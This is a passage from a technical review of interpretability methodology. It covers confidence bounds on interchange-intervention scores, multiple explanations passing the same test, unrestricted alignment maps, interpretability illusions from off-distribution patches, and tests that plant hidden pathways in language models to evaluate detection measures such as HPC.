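Then there is sampling error. Asiaee addresses this with a set of methods called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The simplest applies when the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance. With 95 per cent confidence, the true IIA is then within

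√( ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n) )

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps this is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured 85 per cent could be anything from about 81 to 89.

Researchers often check the score as results come in and stop when it looks good, instead of fixing n in advance. This makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's alternative is an interval that remains valid however often they check. Its basic form is more than twice as wide as the interval for a fixed n, at 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A refined version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. Bets against a wrong value tend to win, so the method rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the imaginary starting money by 20. When the results vary little, this version needs far fewer swaps. In one test, it took 64 swaps to establish that a score was at least 90 per cent,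 compared with 1,141 for the basic form.

Adaptive testing needs another correction, because a researcher who finds a failure will naturally try more swaps like it, which makes the failure rate in the sample too high. Suppose one kind of swap always fails and makes up 10 per cent of the intended population. If the researcher draws 70 per cent of the sample as planned and devotes the other 30 per cent to that kind, it makes up 37 per cent of the sample. Asiaee's method gives each such swap a weight of 10/37, which brings the estimated failure rate back to 10 per cent.

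Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates its score. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, so someone who tries 20 sites would test each at 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. By this standard, many published scores for the best site in a search are less certain than they look.

The choice of swaps can matter far more than any of these corrections. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, compressed one layer from 512 units to 256, and measured how well the result matched the original. The best compressed version scored 99 per cent when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but the same version scored 69 per cent when that chance was 50 per cent.

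Asiaee states that a reliable estimate of a score doesn't establish that the explanation behind it is right. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 110 prompts were enough to certify that restoring three Name Movers recovers at least 90 per cent of the logit difference on average. That result is statistically sound, but the three heads don't include the ones that detect the repeated name. The restored activations already contain the result of that detection.

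## Can several explanations pass the same test?

Even if an explanation scores perfectly on a well-chosen set of swaps, a different explanation of the same network might score just as well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

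### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers usually look for an explanation in one of two ways. Some find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect objects. Others start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that match it, as in the tests on Alpaca. If a network had only one correct explanation, both methods should lead to it.

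The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs A and B is 1. Méloux and colleagues first ran every possible part of the network as if it were a network of its own, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to fit the neuron's activations and the gates feeding into it. The circuits allowed an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

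For the second order, they tested two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They tried every group of neurons as a possible site for the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100 per cent, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to neurons. A network of this depth could compute XOR using any of 56 such formulas, so testing more of them might have produced more matches.

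These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one harmless connection, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. But two different algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that a perfect score doesn't single out one explanation.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first order and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, allow fewer explanations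 than their size suggests.

Nobody can exhaustively search a language model for every circuit that passes the same test. The largest network in the study distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers, only three neurons wide, alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

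### How an unrestricted map makes the test trivial

In those experiments, each variable had to match a group of neurons. DAS is more flexible, because its alignment map can rotate the activations first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

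1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. The network is *input-injective*, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Every layer therefore keeps enough information to tell which input the network received.
3. The network is *output-surjective*, meaning that in every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
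4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions is very demanding. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is almost certain to be input-injective if we ignore numerical rounding. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.

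The proof in effect turns the map into a lookup table. For example, in a network that computes XOR, the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce four different activations at a chosen site, by input-injectivity. The map translates these into the codes (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so either number in a code identifies the input. The first number stands for the algorithm's variable.

Swapping the first number from the source 11 into a run on the base 01 gives the code (4, 2). No ordinary input has this code, so we can choose which activation the map translates it back into. We can also identify from the code which base and source we used, and then look up what the algorithm predicts for this swap. By output-surjectivity, some activation makes the network output that prediction, so we have the map translate the code into that activation.

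The procedure works for any algorithm. If the algorithm's variable is a copy of A, the swap sets A to 1 and leaves B at 1, so the algorithm predicts 0. If the variable is a copy of B, the swap leaves A at 0 and B at 1, so the algorithm predicts 1. We translate (4, 2) into an activation that leads to 0 to confirm the first algorithm, or to 1 to confirm the second. Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed codes, both algorithms have an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

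The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists. A map built this way is an extreme case of overfitting, and someone with a limited number of swaps might never find it.

### A perfect score in an untrained network

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by replacing the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network. They tried it on language models with random weights, which can't do any task. This breaks the fifth assumption, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

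The task was again to pick the indirect object. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They compared only the scores of the two names, so guessing would give an IIA of about 50 per cent. With the non-linear map, untrained models of every size reached 100 per cent.

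This is possible because the activations of an untrained model still depend on the whole sentence. A powerful map can compute the order of the names from these activations and then insert an activation that happens to favour the required name, so the map solves the task rather than the model.

The longer the model had trained, the less powerful the map had to be. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored close to 100 per cent even before then, and continued to do so throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training. The score of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

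Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that a linear map detects real structure while a complex one invents it, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

The flexible maps didn't always succeed. One task from the DAS experiments was to judge whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. The flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on this task in untrained networks. But when the algorithm's variable was a copy of the first item, every kind of map stayed at around 50 per cent, even in trained networks. The theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist, and the researchers suspect that theirs was too small to express it.

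### Limits on the map as part of the claim

The theorem resembles an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If any map between physical states and computational ones is allowed, they argued, almost any object can count as running almost any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the two, and argues that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. Saying that a network implements an algorithm under rotations is therefore a stronger claim than saying it does so under some map.

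They accept real control over the network's output as a minimal sense of "implements", and even a contorted map gives an experimenter that control. But they don't expect such a map to explain much or to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

In one of their examples, an algorithm checks whether each of two pairs of objects matches, then whether the two results agree. A circuit does the same task but stores only D, whether the first pair matches, and E, the final answer. It never stores whether the second pair matches, but a map can recover this because the second pair matches exactly when D and E are equal. With this map, the circuit passes as an implementation of the algorithm.

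Suppose both pairs match, so D and E are both 1. We now set "the first pair matches" to false and leave "the second pair matches" as true. D becomes 0, and E also becomes 0 because the two must stay equal. The circuit then outputs E. This output matches the algorithm's prediction only because the map wrote the new answer directly into E, without the circuit comparing anything.

The difference matters when the objects change. A child who really compares two results should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. The stored-answer circuit gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want maps that follow the system's own way of encoding information. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price-range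 question in Turkish lira.

The most direct evidence for restricting the map comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with six items, where the answer is "true" if either of these equivalent formulas holds:

- (a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)
- c = d and (a = b or e = f)

They trained one network to follow the steps of the first formula and another to follow the second, then tested both algorithms on each network. With a linear map, the correct algorithm scored about 100 per cent in both networks, while the wrong one scored around 75 per cent in the first and 65 per cent in the second. With a non-linear map, the two algorithms scored almost the same. This is good evidence that a restricted map can distinguish algorithms when a flexible one can't. But the training had placed each variable in a fixed set of neurons, which is ideal for a linear map,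 and an ordinary network may not store its variables so neatly.

So the reply leaves open which restriction is right. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to encode a symbol and the vector's length to encode the symbol's position, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model, but most researchers have only looked for linear encodings. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a linear map will miss a variable with a non-linear encoding, but a high score means less if we allow richer maps to find it.

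Linear maps can also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* reports that variables the models don't use got high scores with linear maps, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. The next section explains how this happens.

### Untrained networks and unfamiliar names

An alternative to restricting the map is to check how much of its score depends on the network. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca by using the score from an untrained network as the baseline. By this standard, the eight-layer map's near-perfect score on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model doesn't count as evidence, because the map scored about as well before the model was trained.

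A low baseline can be misleading, though. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the map made no progress between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps of its own training, then suddenly improved. A researcher who stopped after 5,000 steps would have recorded a low baseline and taken a high score in the trained model as strong evidence. Untrained networks also lack structure that a map could exploit in a trained one, such as a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A map that misuses such a direction could easily beat the baseline.

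The other check is to test the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. How well this works depends on how those inputs differ from the training data. In the main Pythia experiment, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, and the untrained models still scored 100 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues also used different names for the test, the map no longer worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear one did reasonably well. The untrained model's score had depended on names the map had already seen, and holding out only sentences didn't reveal this.

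The result with new names is fairly strong evidence that the map found something the network had learned in training. It doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is the best description of what the network learned, because the experiment tested no other algorithm. Another algorithm might have scored about as well. In the six-item task, where the test inputs were also all new, the wrong algorithm scored almost as high as the right one when the map was non-linear.

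### Reporting which explanations remain

Joshi and colleagues suggest a way to report results that don't single out one explanation. They want researchers to state three things:

- the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question
- the *intervention class*, which is the set of changes the experimenter can make
- the *equivalence class*, which is the set of hypotheses that these changes can't tell apart

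They illustrate the last of these with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings belong to the same equivalence class for someone who can only look at them and weigh them, but someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

Suppose we claim that a model uses a shortcut, rule 2 from the start of this report, which gives "contradiction" whenever sentence B contains a negation. The estimand could be the average change in the share of "contradiction" answers when we remove the negation from B without changing the right answer. The intervention class could be rewordings of B, such as "not open" to "closed", that leave sentence A unchanged, on a stated set of sentence pairs.

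To find the equivalence class, we look for other rules that would give the same result. The table shows the predictions of four rules for the shop example, with the prediction for sentence A before the slash and the one for sentence B after it.

| Rule for answering "contradiction" | open / not open | open / closed | closed / not open |
|---|---|---|---|
| the meanings conflict | contradiction | contradiction | no contradiction |
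| B contains a negation | contradiction | no contradiction | contradiction |
| B repeats A and adds a negation | contradiction | no contradiction | no contradiction |
| the meanings conflict or B contains a negation | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

The rewording in the third column of the table separates the second and third rules from the other two, but not from each other. If the model changes its answer, we know it isn't simply comparing meanings, but not whether it uses A at all. If the answer stays the same, the model may still be using the negation, because the fourth rule also predicts no change. Adding the edit to A in the last column separates all four rules.

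Suppose the model answers as the second rule predicts. It might be responding only to the word "not" or to negations in general, and more edits could show which. It might also be comparing the two meanings correctly and then discarding the result, which only an intervention inside the network could reveal.

A careful version of the claim might be: "On these pairs, rewording B without its negation lowered the share of 'contradiction' answers by 60 percentage points, and changing the meaning of A had no effect. The edits can't show whether the model compares the meanings internally." This is less striking than "the model uses a shortcut", but another researcher would know how to check it and which experiment to run next.

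The proposal doesn't reduce the number of explanations that fit the evidence. No one can write out an equivalence class in full, because it includes rules that nobody has thought of. A published list of remaining hypotheses is best read as those the researchers considered.

### When the remaining explanations predict the same failure

Sometimes the difference between the remaining explanations doesn't matter in practice. If all of them predict that the model will answer "contradiction" for the closed shop, we already know enough to decide whether to rely on the model for such sentences. Méloux and colleagues call this a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. They compare it with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

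The comparison only works for inputs on which the explanations agree. The rules "B contains a negation" and "B contains an odd number of negations" give the same answer for every pair in the table. But if A is "The shop is open" and B is "It is not true that the shop is not open", the first rule predicts "contradiction" and the second doesn't. Geiger and colleagues add that people often want to know what a system will do after further training. Two networks that give identical answers today may change differently, depending on how they reach those answers.

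The remaining differences matter most to someone who wants to repair the model. A model that never compares the meanings has to learn to do so, while one that compares them and discards the result may only need to stop discarding it. An engineer who knows the right algorithm still doesn't know which neurons to change if the algorithm could match many different sets of them. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that knowing the group of directions that carries a concept can be enough to steer a model towards it, but editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements.

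Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity never narrowed the candidates down to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. It is more useful to look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. For example, if one explanation implies that the network compares the meanings and another implies that it doesn't, we can look for a site that carries the result of the comparison and check whether restoring its influence corrects the answer.

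## Can an intervention give the expected answer by the wrong route?

Suppose we think a network compares two sentences correctly and then discards the result. We patch a direction in the activations that seems to carry the comparison, and the answer changes as predicted. This can still mislead us, because the patch may create *off-distribution* activations, meaning ones that no ordinary input produces. Later layers may then produce the expected answer through a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that an intervention can activate but ordinary inputs never do.

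### A patch that activates an unused coordinate

Patching a whole site copies in an activation that the site takes on another input, but patching along a direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the result may be an activation that the site doesn't take on any input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a two-dimensional example of how this can go wrong.

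In their example, the first coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later computation uses that coordinate. The second coordinate can change the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. Patching the first coordinate has no effect on the output, and patching the second only replaces 0 with 0.

Now we patch from A = (1, 0) into B = (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

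patched activation = B + (v·A − v·B) · v

Here v·A is 1/√2 and v·B is −1/√2. The difference is √2, so patching adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B, giving (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate now has a value it never takes on ordinary inputs, and the output changes. The diagonal correlates with the concept because of the first coordinate, but it affects the output through the second.

The same thing can happen beside a route that works normally. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that copies a number x. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

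0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The number reaches the output through h₃. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ also gives 5, so the outputs of interchange interventions don't distinguish the two patches. A linear map can therefore score well on a variable the network doesn't use, which is the problem *Parasite Features* reports.

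Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely leaves the output at 1, because the hidden units become (5, 0, 1). When patching one direction within a site has a large effect but patching the whole site has none, the single-direction patch probably worked by mixing two activations.

### An MLP block in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the indirect-object task. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, the S-Inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the MLP block between the two groups of heads. But when Makelov and colleagues used DAS, which learns directions that make swaps succeed, they found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the position.

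The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on new sentences. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name has a higher logit than the right one on average.

| What the patch replaces | In the MLP block | In the residual stream after it |
|---|---|---|
| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

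The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions removed most of the patch's effect. Replacing the block's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with a stronger effect after giving the block random weights, so finding such a direction is no evidence that the block learned to carry the position.

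In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Everything that later layers receive at that token passes through this site, so a patch there is less likely to succeed through a hidden pathway.

Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the directions that doesn't influence the block's output. They show that small edits to a block's weights can work by the same route, which may explain why researchers have been able to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

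### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these successes an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the geometry behind them is common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the test in the second row of the table also rejects h₃ in the copying network, although h₃ clearly carries the number. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2), and only the second part affects the output. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

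That figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it removes the objection. But the rescaled test is no better, because the diagonal now passes too. When a network has a single output, the part of any direction that affects the output points the same way. The copying network is therefore a poor guide to how the test performs in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs.

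They also argue, more convincingly, that the same network computes x − x + x if we use the two diagonals of the h₁–h₂ plane as axes. The patch replaces the first x, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the patch replaces a real copy of the input that another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of separate components. They also find it implausible that every MLP block between two communicating components contains a pair of signals that cancel.

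The two groups also disagree about whether DAS found anything in the MLP block. The patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues interpret the low figure as a failure to find structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components carry this signal, so a patch to one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the logit difference. On average, this patch reduces the right name from about 33 times as likely as the wrong one to about 6 times. A researcher who judged the direction by its IIA would have discarded it despite this effect.

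Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other pair.

Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* still argues in its abstract that such pathways should be common in practice. Researchers still dispute whether a route like this is part of the network's mechanism. The answer matters less for diagnosing a fault, because whether the route is unused or its signals cancel, it adds nothing to the output in ordinary runs and so can't cause an ordinary error.

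### When leaving the natural range does harm

Many patches create off-distribution activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the natural set unless every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is natural.

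They also tested three common methods in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations did from each other.

This does no harm to most claims if later computation ignores the difference. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, it doesn't matter whether a patch sets it to 0.2 or to 5. Grant and colleagues contrast this with a small network that adds up three units and answers "A" if the sum is positive and "B" otherwise. They take activations from class B and add the average difference between the two classes:

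| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to "A". The patched second example uses unit 1, as a natural A does, but the first uses only unit 3, which no natural example activates. Such a patch may also look safe on one set of inputs but fail on another. In an extended version of the network, for example, activity in unit 3 makes a third answer, "C", easier to trigger.

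Which unit produces the output matters if the aim is to explain how the network normally recognises an A, but it may not matter if the aim is only to control the output.

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the risk by adding a penalty when DAS learns its directions:

total loss = loss for missing the predicted answer + ε · distance from matching natural activations

The matching activations come from ordinary inputs whose variables already have the values the swap is meant to produce. The researchers average these activations and penalise the patched activation for differing from the average. When they repeated the price-range experiment on a language model, a small ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial classification task, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions transfer to new classes.

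The penalty discourages harmless differences as well as harmful ones, and a patch can still use a hidden pathway even when the remaining distance is small. Grant and colleagues do not give a general way to tell which differences are harmful. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, nevertheless builds a check for harmful differences into software for studying reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The check flags a patched activation that is unusually far from natural ones, and labels the patch pernicious if its effect is also large.

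### Planting pathways to find out which tests work

Nobody can evaluate such a check without knowing which successes are false. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value that u·x reaches on any of their prompts. The unit is then silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same, but a patch that pushes x far enough along u activates it. Each configuration has 24 such units, which affect the output in one of four ways:

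- **Silent:** new units write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** they drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** they drive 128 existing neurons, each capped so that it never leaves its natural range.

The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are *visible*, in the sense that at least one neuron takes a value it doesn't take in ordinary runs. With an in-range pathway, only the combination of values is unnatural, as with the trainee who has a director's salary in the loan example.

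In one task, the models chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, average differences and several forms of DAS. When a patch had produced the expected answer, they counted it as a false success if switching off the planted units changed the answer back.

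### Distance from natural activations

If hidden pathways require unnatural activations, activations from false successes should lie further from natural activations than those from genuine successes. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours (local PCA). On the gender task, both measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than chance, because the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

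Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Reversing the test to distrust patches that stay close to natural activations wouldn't fix it, because both measures were near chance on the agreement task in the two Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance, the measure in Nadaf's software, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, but its results were also inconsistent.

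Distance was more useful when applied to all interventions, including failed ones. The nearest-neighbour measure usually did better than chance at finding those in which a planted pathway supplied most of the margin between the two answers. But it failed to show whether a successful patch was genuine, which is what a researcher who already has one needs to know.

### Clamping the later neurons

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the patch. *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC) measures how much of an answer depends on later neurons being outside their natural range:

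1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at either end.
2. Apply the patch and note the answer and its margin, which is the logit difference in its favour.
3. Run the patched model again, but clamp every later neuron to its range from ordinary runs with that answer.
4. Calculate HPC = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin in ordinary runs.

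Suppose a patch puts "she" ahead by 4, clamping reduces this lead to 1, and the typical margin is 3. Then HPC is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so unnatural activity contributed as much as a typical margin. In Grant and colleagues' small network, clamping would hold unit 3 at 0, so the patched first example would lose its entire score while the second's would stay the same.

The table shows how well each test separated false successes from genuine ones. Each range covers the average AUROCs for the four models and two tasks.

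| Test | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after moving activations towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC scores high on visible pathways partly because Liu and Chen designed these pathways to push neurons outside their range, which is what HPC checks for. For silent units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, and they defined a false success by switching the pathway off. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

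Basic HPC was unreliable on in-range pathways, which are the harder test. The variant in the last row first replaces each later layer's activation with a nearby combination that resembles ordinary runs. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but on the gender task Qwen stayed at 0.48 and GPT-2 at 0.57. A low HPC therefore doesn't rule out that a patch produced the expected answer by the wrong route.

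Individual scores can also change a lot between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of false successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The averages over many configurations are therefore more reliable than any one result.

### Optimisation finds the easier route

The way DAS learns its directions does not favour the model's own mechanism over a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with visible pathways. The pathways' planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

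The share depends on how easy the alternatives are. On the agreement task, it was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but between 47 and 76 per cent in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways much less, with shares of 6 to 25 per cent on the gender task.

Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, and the direction it had learned in the unmodified model. The search should fail if these directions contain the genuine signal. On the gender task, with visible pathways present, it still succeeded in 8 to 26 per cent of attempts, and at least three quarters of those successes worked mainly through planted units.

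Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped a great deal in GPT-2, the only model tested with the penalty. For unrestricted DAS on the gender task, the share of successes that ran mainly through visible pathways fell from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. For restricted DAS, the penalty lowered the success rate, but almost all the remaining successes were still false, because a penalty can steer the search towards the natural mechanism only if the search is allowed to reach it.

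The directions can also be chosen without using the answers. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activations into groups of directions so that each point lies close to its nearest neighbour within each group. In tests on known GPT-2 circuits, the effect of patching one piece of information was, on average, more concentrated in a single group than with the other divisions they tried. Because the search doesn't use the answers, it isn't rewarded for finding a hidden pathway, though a patch along the resulting directions could still activate one.

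### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show whether DAS misleads researchers in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen also measured HPC in the four models without planted units. They counted a success as suspect if its HPC was above 1. For full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and the share in Qwen was no higher.

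To check what this count could miss, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range ones. The count's low figures are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their usual range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations.

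Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes were suspect when the search excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction DAS had already learned. When it excluded the four main directions, 47 of 155 were suspect. Both rates are about 30 per cent, but the search succeeded in only 6 per cent of attempts. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of search succeeded far more often, and none of its 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspect. Those successes probably used parts of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions.

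All of Qwen's suspect successes involved patches at the last token, and these patches pushed normally active neurons too far rather than activating normally inactive ones. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the measured loss. A researcher who finds such a direction should check it further before treating it as part of the model's reasoning.

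### What networks with known circuits can prove

Researchers can obtain a network with a known mechanism by translating a program directly into weights, or by training a network to contain a chosen circuit, as Mueller and colleagues did for the indirect-object task. Liu and Chen instead added a small part to an existing model. This keeps the model's ordinary computation realistic, but they know the mechanism of only the part they added.

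Such networks are most useful for exposing a method's failures. A distance measure that misses planted false successes can't be a general test for false successes. Detecting the planted ones is weaker evidence that a measure works, because natural hidden pathways may not resemble planted ones. The distance measures may also fail less badly in natural models. Liu and Chen chose the strength of their pathways without evidence of how strong natural ones are, and weaker pathways might need larger patches that are easier to detect.

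We also can't use known circuits to estimate how common false successes are in an unmodified model, although planted pathways can help us estimate a test's error rates. The chance that a flagged success is false depends on both. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of false successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. If 1 per cent of all successes are false, only about 15 per cent of the flagged ones are false. If 30 per cent are false, about 89 per cent of the flagged ones are.

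What counts as "natural" also depends on the prompts. Liu and Chen took each neuron's range from the same kinds of short sentences they intervened on. A value outside that range might be ordinary when the model processes a recipe or code. The patch would then have used a computation that the model normally uses for other text but not for this task. Recording the ranges on more varied text would help distinguish such computations from ones that are unusual for the model on any text, but the wider ranges would also make HPC miss more of the pathways it now detects.

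## Does correcting the fault confirm the diagnosis?

If researchers have found the cause of an error, removing that cause should remove the error. But the error may also disappear if they change something else. Suppose a model multiplies too early in a calculation because it misreads the parentheses. Any change that makes the model less likely to multiply could correct the answer, even if the model still misreads the parentheses.

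### Predicting errors from the shape of a computation

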